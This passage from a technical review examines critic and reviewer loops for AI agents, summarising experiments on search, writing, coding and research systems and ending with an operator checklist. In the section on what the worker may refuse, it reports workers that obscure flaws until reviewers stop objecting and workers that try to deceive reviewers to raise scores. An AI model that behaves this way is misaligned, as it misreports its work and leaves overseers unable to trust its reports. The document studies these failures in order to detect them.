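| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 middle | 2.79 | 2.44 | 2.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 high | 4.55 | 2.00 | 4.85 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | All 50 | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 33 low | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 13 middle | 2.66 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4 high | 4.67 | 3.15 | 3.64 |

Criticism of the plan lowered the overall score for both models. A critic at that point has no results to examine, and a change to the plan affects the whole analysis. Criticism at the end helped GPT-OSS-120B but slightly lowered the Qwen model's average, because the losses on its better answers outweighed the gains on its poor ones.

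The breakdown by original score is less reliable than the overall averages because each high-scoring group had only four questions. Regression to the mean also affects it, as it did the results on Snorkel AI's easy and hard tasks.

### A critic that guides a search

Some systems try many options, keep the best so far, and use a critic's assessment to choose what to try next. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a search for the best way to train a predictor on a table of data. Each option combined a type of model, a way of preparing the data and a group of training settings. A search could try eight of the 96 options.

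Du and colleagues had trained and scored all 96 options in advance, so in this experiment the results of the paths not taken were known. They compared four ways of choosing:

- at random, with no critic
- at random again, with a different random seed
- on the recommendation of a language model
- by always taking the best remaining option, which no real system could do

The second arm is called "random feedback", but it passed no feedback to a model, so it can't show whether the content of the criticism matters.

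The final score was the chosen predictor's AUC, also called AUROC. The search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets when guided by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The typical loss was about 0.03. On Adult, a set of census records, AUC fell by 0.245, from 0.93 to 0.68.

There was little to gain in return, since even the perfect chooser beat random search by less than 0.01 on every dataset in the main estimate. Eight random picks usually included an option close to the best. A critic could help more on a problem where good options are rarer.

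Most newer or larger models did far less harm. The table shows each model's best and worst results relative to random search on up to six of the datasets.

| Model guiding the search | Worst change in AUC | Best change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −0.245 | +0.006 |
| Ministral-3B (2025) | −0.210 | 0.000 |
| Ministral-3-8B (2025) | −0.012 | +0.001 |
| Ministral-14B | −0.012 | +0.012 |
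| Qwen3-32B | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.001 | +0.006 |

The gain of 0.012 can exceed 0.01 because random search did unusually badly on that dataset in these eight runs. Du and colleagues chose the six datasets partly because Llama-3.1-8B had done badly on them, so the table can't show how common harm is.

The largest loss also depended heavily on the setup. In another experiment, with ten rounds instead of eight, the same Llama model lost only 0.0002 on the Adult dataset. With 20 rounds and 250 options, its losses on three datasets fell to nearly zero. It had no clear effect on credit scoring or text classification and brought small gains in forecasting and document retrieval.

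The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of criticism. In each round, a single model call both assessed the results so far and named the next option, and the random searches used no language model at all. Llama-3.1-8B may have assessed the results badly, or it may have assessed them well and then chosen a poor option.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

A search that keeps its best result can tolerate many mistakes. In one run on the Adult dataset, the first option used LightGBM and scored 0.930. The Llama model's output repeatedly mentioned how well LightGBM had done, but all its later picks scored lower, and the last reached only 0.651. The search still returned the first option, so the only harm from the bad advice was a missed chance to find something better.

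How much that chance helps depends on the kind of error the critic makes. Suppose one option in ten is excellent. Eight random picks have a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, of including at least one excellent option. If the critic's advice is pure noise, the picks are still random and the probability stays at 57%. If the critic steers four of the eight picks towards poor options, only the other four can find an excellent one, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

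Du and colleagues tested this by corrupting the choices of a good guide on nine datasets. Replacing all the choices with random ones lowered AUC by at most 0.005, while using the worst remaining option every time lowered it by between 0.02 and 0.09. The loss exceeded 0.01 only when at least 60% of the choices were replaced with the worst option.

They summarise the trade-off in a simple model. In each round, the critic gives good advice with probability q, which is as useful as picking the best of m random options. With probability β, it wastes the round on an option that cannot improve the result. Otherwise, the choice is random. A good round is worth m random picks, a wasted round none, and any other round one, so the average value of a round is:

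q·m + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β

A round of random search is worth exactly one pick, so the critic can help only if:

q(m − 1) > β

If the critic gives good advice in 30% of rounds and m is 3, the left side is 0.6, so the critic must waste fewer than 60% of rounds.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose half of all options are excellent and the same critic wastes 30% of rounds. A random pick is excellent 50% of the time, while the critic's pick is excellent with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5³) + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 46%. Choosing the best of three is worth less than three separate picks here because a single pick is often excellent anyway. The condition is most accurate when improvements are rare.

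Du and colleagues did not measure q, m or β for any real critic, so an operator can't use the condition to certify one. The condition does suggest limiting how long bad advice can continue. In one test on six datasets, whenever the model's last choice had not improved on the best result so far, they ignored the model for a round and picked at random. The average result went from 0.0054 AUC below random search to 0.0005 above it, so an operator could do almost as well with random search and no critic.

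## Setting the rules of the loop

An operator can limit the harm a critic does without improving the critic. The occasional random picks in Du and colleagues' search limited harm in this way. A review loop gives the operator more ways to do it, because the operator decides what the reviewer reads, what its objections can block, which draft to keep and when the loop ends.

Two research systems show how developers have made these choices. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system that takes a machine-learning project from idea to paper. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench in which AI agents work on open problems alongside a mathematician.

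| | ARIS | AI co-mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One, by default from a different model family than the worker | Several |
| What it reads | The files themselves, not the worker's summary | The written report, with tools to check references, code output and logic |
| Memory between rounds | Fresh or continuing, depending on the task | Continuing |
| When the loop ends | Score above 6 out of 10 with every critical item resolved, or after four rounds | Every reviewer approves, or the worker reports that it is stuck |

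Neither paper tests any of these rules separately. The main evidence for ARIS is one overnight run on one paper. Over four rounds, the reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5, while the system ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues do not generalise from this run.

The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, compared with 19% for the Gemini model it runs on. The 48% score measures the whole system, which had parallel lines of work, search tools and no limit on model calls in addition to its review loop.

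### Whether to review at all

Comparing against a no-review control can overstate the reviewer's effect, because a worker may improve its draft on a second look whatever the reviewer writes.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a model grades. The worker was always Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and it revised the same first drafts with different feedback. Before revision, the drafts scored 72.3 on average.

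| What the worker received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No criticism | +0.97 |
| Generic criticism | +1.01 |
| Criticism of a different draft | +0.55 |
| Criticism from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model | +1.49 |
| Criticism from a small critic trained for this worker | +2.78 |

With the larger model's criticism, the second draft scored 1.49 points higher than the first. About two thirds of that gain was available without any criticism, so the reviewer added about half a point. An operator who compared only the two drafts would have credited the reviewer with the whole gain.

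A second look doesn't always help this much. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, restarting a coding agent on its faulty code did not help unless the agent received a message that verification had failed. With the message, the share of request chains completed rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Chains normally took a median of roughly 180 to 740 model calls, and the repairs added between 47 and 294 per chain, so review can account for a large share of the calls.

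The right rules can also differ between stages of one project. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a reviewer periodically criticises the novelty, rigour and direction of the work. The reviewer takes no part in the opening rounds, when the agent is exploring a dataset without a fixed hypothesis, and joins once there is a hypothesis to test.

Skipping early review should protect rough ideas from a standard meant for finished claims. Queen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without early review, so this benefit is a reasonable guess. The drawback is that nobody checks the early analyses, so an operator should have them reviewed before the agent builds on them. The alternative is to keep the reviewer and change what it rewards, as Agon does with its table of likelihood and impact.

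### Which reviewer

ARIS pairs models from different families to avoid shared blind spots. Yang and colleagues support this with earlier studies of debate and an analogy to game theory, which they say is not a formal result. They have proposed a proper test, which would compare self-review, review by a copy of the worker and review by a model from another family on at least 12 draft papers, with equal computing power for each.

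The evidence on using a reviewer from another model family is mixed. Tanveer's other-family reviewer raised far fewer false alarms than self-review, but the models also differed in other ways. The GPT reviewers in BOBA were more lenient with their own code but not much worse at judging it, so changing the family may mostly change how strict the reviewer is.

Models from different companies also fail on the same work. In BOBA, all ten models failed the same 16% of the 280 chains on their first attempts, and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of unanimous chains would have been less than one. Some tasks are harder for every model, and these figures describe workers, not reviewers, but they are still a reason not to assume that models from two companies give independent opinions.

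Using a larger critic may not help much either. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues replaced smaller critics with larger ones while keeping the drafts and the worker the same. A judge model rated the larger critics' feedback more highly, but on average the worker followed it no more closely and improved its drafts hardly any more. When they instead kept the feedback the same and used a larger worker, it followed the feedback much more closely and improved the drafts much more. For writing tasks, at least, extra money may be better spent on a larger worker.

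Their own solution was to train the critic on what a particular worker does with its feedback. The critic writes four criticisms of the same draft, and the worker revises the draft under each. A judge model then reads the task, draft, criticism and revision, and scores the criticism from 1 to 10. The score depends on whether the criticism found a real weakness, whether the worker followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the text still does what the user asked. Training makes the critic more likely to produce the criticisms that scored above the average of the four.

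This worked better than simpler rewards. A critic trained on the full score produced a gain of 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for one trained only on the quality of the final revision and 1.90 for one trained only on how good its criticism looked.

A critic also helped more when it was trained for the worker it reviewed. In a further experiment, the worker also learned from the revisions that each critic prompted. Its score rose by 3.63 points with a critic trained for it, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 points with critics trained for two smaller models. An operator who upgrades the worker should therefore test the critic again, even if the critic hasn't changed.

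When the critic and worker trained in alternating rounds, the worker's research reports covered 76.1% of the reference points, up from 71.9%, and contradicted slightly fewer. So the improvement doesn't seem to have come from including less. But the experiments used small models and covered only writing and research reports, and a model judged nearly all the results.

Most operators won't train a critic, but they can use the same method to choose one, by giving each candidate reviewer the same drafts, having their own worker revise the drafts using each reviewer's feedback, and comparing the revisions.

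### What the reviewer sees

In ARIS, the worker gives the reviewer a list of file paths and the purpose of the review, and the reviewer opens the files itself. Yang and colleagues argue that a reviewer that reads the worker's summary judges the summary rather than the work, as the evaluating agent did in Trehan and Chopra's system.

ARIS offers three levels of access: the manuscript alone, the manuscript with its result files, or the whole code repository.

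Queen and colleagues measured how much the project record helps an auditing model find false claims. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project and altered 25 to exaggerate the results. They scored the model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of flagged claims that were really false. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the false ones.

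The gap is this large partly because each false claim in the test contradicted something in the record. An error in the record itself would be harder to find. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which makes no biological sense. A later audit caught the mistake, but by then the mistake had compromised one round's conclusion.

Access also helps less when the evidence is hard to find. In a project by another system, Kosmos, a report put coverage at 58.7% when it was actually 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the correct number was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. An operator can help by requiring the worker to list the supporting file next to each claim.

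Wider access has drawbacks. It gives the reviewer more to read, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may send confidential code to an outside company.

Another choice is whether the reviewer remembers earlier rounds. A reviewer that does can check whether the worker fixed what it asked for, but it may also be biased toward its first opinion. One that starts fresh avoids that bias, but it can raise new objections every round, and the loop may never settle. ARIS requires a fresh reviewer for checking the numbers in a paper and allows a continuing one when the main question is whether earlier problems are gone. Neither paper compares the two approaches. A sensible compromise is to use a continuing reviewer during the loop and a fresh one at the end that has not seen the exchange that produced the final draft.

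### What a criticism must contain

BOBA provides the best measurement of how much it helps to give a model detailed feedback. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told only that verification had failed, they repaired about 30% of their mistakes in one round. Repeating that message after each failed repair raised the total to 54–59% over eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. A single message naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

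Those details came from real tests. A language model can supply equally specific details about a fault that does not exist, and the worker may then try to fix it. An operator can reduce this risk by letting an objection block the work only if it comes with evidence that someone else can check:

- for code, an input on which the program fails
- for a report, the exact sentence at fault and the source or result that contradicts it
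- for a proof, the step that fails and, if possible, a counterexample

Software can confirm that a quoted sentence exists, but not that the objection follows from it. In one of Tanveer's cases, for example, the reviewer cited a real theorem and was still wrong.

The rule also lowers recall when a reviewer correctly suspects an error but has to stay silent because it can't prove it. The operator can let the reviewer raise such suspicions as questions, which the worker should answer but which don't block approval. None of the experiments described so far measures how many false alarms a quotation rule removes or how many real errors it keeps the reviewer from reporting.

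Ranking objections addresses the problem that Kirgis and colleagues saw, where agents gave similar weight to a fatal flaw and a small complaint. The proof checker in ARIS records whether a step is wrong and, separately, whether the error affects the whole result, one part, or only the presentation. The system's stopping rule requires only critical items to be resolved. A reviewer could rank a serious fault as minor, so the planted-error test should check whether the reviewer ranks errors correctly as well as whether it detects them.

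A review form can also make the loop over-cautious. ARIS sorts each experimental claim into supported, partly supported or invalidated, with no category for a claim that is weaker than the evidence allows. One of its editing steps removes unnecessary hedging, but that step cannot restore a finding the worker has dropped. Adding an "understated" category to the form takes almost no effort and gives the reviewer a reason to ask for a stronger claim.

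### What the worker may refuse

Imbue's softer instruction let the worker skip a fix it wasn't confident about, which reduced overreach. The two research systems are stricter. In the AI co-mathematician, a report is finished only when every reviewer approves it, so a worker that disagrees must persuade the reviewers or report that it is stuck. In ARIS, the worker must try at least two different remedies before it marks an issue as unresolved. That is reasonable when the fault is real, but the attempts are wasted if the reviewer flagged a fault that doesn't exist.

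According to Zheng and colleagues, a worker that can neither fix a flaw nor leave it in place may keep rewriting the argument until the reviewers stop objecting, even though the flaw is still there and has become harder to see. They call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare, but give no rate. Yang and colleagues also report that workers will try to deceive the reviewer to raise the score quickly, and they don't count the cases either. Both are plausible observations by people who built and ran the systems, and an operator should watch for the behaviour, but the papers don't show how often to expect it.

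Making the worker respond to every rejection did little harm in BOBA when correct code was rarely rejected. BOBA rejected correct code at random, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra left the code working in about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most two points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of real feedback.

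The agents that Mao and colleagues falsely blamed for a later problem did far more damage to correct work than the agents in BOBA did. The tasks differed, but so did the criticism, because workers in BOBA learned only that verification had failed. A bare rejection gives a worker no imaginary fault to fix, so it can check its code, find nothing wrong and resubmit it. If that explanation is right, detail makes criticism more useful when it is true and more harmful when it is false, which is another reason to require evidence for a criticism.

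If the worker can decline a change, the loop needs a rule for who settles the dispute. A worker that decides alone can keep its errors by rejecting valid criticism, but if the reviewer decides, the worker is back to making changes just to satisfy it. A test can settle some disputes. For others, the worker can give its reason and evidence, as Fujimura's agent had to, and a third model or a person can decide. ARIS already has a third model that can diagnose a problem after two failed fixes, and that model could also judge whether the problem exists.

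Sometimes the reviewer itself drops an objection after seeing evidence. In one session with DiscoveryAgent, the auditing agent withdrew an objection about the statistics after a person pointed to a figure that answered it. A reviewer that drops objections this easily might also withdraw a sound one, so the log should record every withdrawal.

### Which version to keep

Most loops deliver the last draft, even if an earlier one was better. Keeping the original takes only storage space, but choosing between the versions requires another judgement, which may also be wrong.

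Suppose a judge compares the first and final answers and picks the right one with probability a whenever exactly one of them is right. The loop then keeps a share a of its repairs and 1 − a of its damages. With p, r and d as before, review helps when:

p·r·a > (1 − p)·d·(1 − a)

At the rates of Tanveer's self-review, a judge that is right 75% of the time lowers the break-even failure rate from 24% to 9%. For a worker that fails on 10% of tasks, the judge turns a loss of about three points into a result close to zero. For Tanveer's actual worker, which failed on 48%, the judge would have changed nothing overall, because it would have prevented about two points of damage but also discarded about two points of repairs.

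Comparing versions is therefore most useful with a strong worker, provided the judge is good enough. The reviewers in BOBA might not be, since they judged single programs barely better than chance, though comparing two programs side by side is a different task. The judge should see the versions in random order and without the criticism, so that it doesn't reward a draft just for following the criticism.

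Where tests exist, the comparison should include every test the original passed. In BOBA, more chains ended successfully with repair rounds, but the rounds also raised, by three to nine percentage points, the share of chains in which something that had worked later broke.

Rejected drafts are worth keeping too. The mathematician Marc Lackenby asked the AI co-mathematician about an open problem in group theory. One group of agents wrote a proof, and a reviewer correctly rejected it because it had a gap. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and knew how to fill the gap, and the problem is now solved. A system that deleted rejected drafts would have lost the solution. Review also contributed an idea, since one of the reviewing agents had suggested the method used in the draft.

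### When to stop

Many loops end the first time the reviewer accepts an answer. Suppose the reviewer catches a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, independently in each round, and the worker never fixes it. The answer has a 40% chance of passing in the first round and an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of passing within four rounds.

Repairs only partly solve this. If each rejection leads to a repair 30% of the time, and repaired answers then stay right, four reviews turn 30% of the wrong answers into right ones, but the critic approves another 67% while they are still wrong. After a single review, 18% would be repaired, 40% wrongly approved and 42% still under objection. The extra rounds repair some of the answers under objection, but the critic ends up approving most of them uncorrected.

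One remedy is to require two acceptances in a row. For the answer that is never repaired, this lowers the chance of passing within four rounds from 87% to 35%. A right answer that draws a false alarm in 10% of reviews still has a 97% chance of passing, if the worker leaves it unchanged. The rule adds at least one review per answer.

A score threshold has the same weakness. Suppose the threshold is 6, a paper deserves a 5, and the reviewer's scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 1. Each score has about a 16% chance of exceeding 6, so an unchanged paper has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in four rounds. ARIS guards against this by also requiring the worker to resolve every critical item, but this only helps if the reviewer has found those items.

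Requiring several reviewers to agree creates the opposite problem. If five reviewers must all approve and each has a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one blocks a right answer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But if each catches 60% of wrong answers, only about 1% of wrong answers get past all five.

These figures assume that every verdict is independent. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, and one reviewer often repeats its own. The table shows what happens if the verdicts are all the same in half of the cases or in every case.

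| Outcome | Independent verdicts | Same verdict in half of cases | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts an unrepaired wrong answer within four rounds | 87% | 64% | 40% |
| At least one of five reviewers blocks a right answer | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| All five reviewers accept a wrong answer | 1% | 21% | 40% |

Correlation makes the first two figures less alarming, but it also removes most of the protection a panel seems to offer. Five reviewers who always agree do no better than one and cost five times as much. Repeating the review or requiring two acceptances in a row doesn't help either. An operator can estimate the correlation by giving the reviewers the same planted errors and counting how often they all miss one.

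Correlation between rounds may also help explain the second failure that Zheng and colleagues report, in which the worker and reviewers never agree. If five independent reviewers formed a new opinion each round, they would unanimously approve a correct answer within four rounds 97% of the time. But a reviewer that remembers its objection will probably repeat it. Some of the disputed arguments may also have been wrong in ways the worker couldn't fix.

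Either way, the result gets worse over many rounds as the reasoning fills up with fabrications, a decline that Zheng and colleagues call a "death spiral". They give no rate for this either, but early users noticed it and learned to trust such work less. Yang and colleagues also warn that too many rounds can make a paper worse.

A limit on rounds ends the disagreement but doesn't address false consensus, which looks like success. Four rounds is a defensible limit because later rounds added little in BOBA, though that result comes from two models and rejections without explanation. The exact number matters less than what the system reports when it reaches the limit. The AI co-mathematician marks the work as unfinished and warns the user that problems may remain. If a loop returns its fourth draft without saying why it stopped, the reader can't tell whether the critic approved the draft or the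 loop ran out of rounds.

To catch false consensus, a fresh reviewer can read the final draft and then go through the earlier objections. For each one, it should find either a correction or evidence that the objection was mistaken. If the disputed step has only become longer or vaguer, the objection is still open.

### A checklist for one deployment

Suppose a research agent runs experiments overnight and writes a report that someone will use the next day. The operator could set these rules.

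| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| On a sample of projects, compare the loop with the same agent working without a reviewer on an equal budget | Review that costs money and lowers quality |
| Leave the reviewer out until the agent has a hypothesis to test | Ambitious ideas abandoned too early |
| Have the reviewer open the logs and result files itself | Missed errors that the worker's summary conceals |
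| Let an objection block the report only if it cites a failed test, a result or a quoted line | False alarms |
| Rank the objections, and require an experiment for a serious one if the budget allows | Caveats in place of evidence |
| Ask which claims are weaker than the evidence | Over-caution |
| Let the worker decline an objection with evidence, and send disputes to a third judge | Damage by an obedient worker, and false consensus |
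| After each fix, rerun every check that passed before | Overreach |
| Keep all drafts, and compare the first with the last without showing which is which | Damage that the final draft hides |
| Stop after four rounds and list the open objections at the top of the report | Endless disagreement |
| Have a fresh reviewer check the final draft against the earlier objections | Approval of an error that has only become harder to see |
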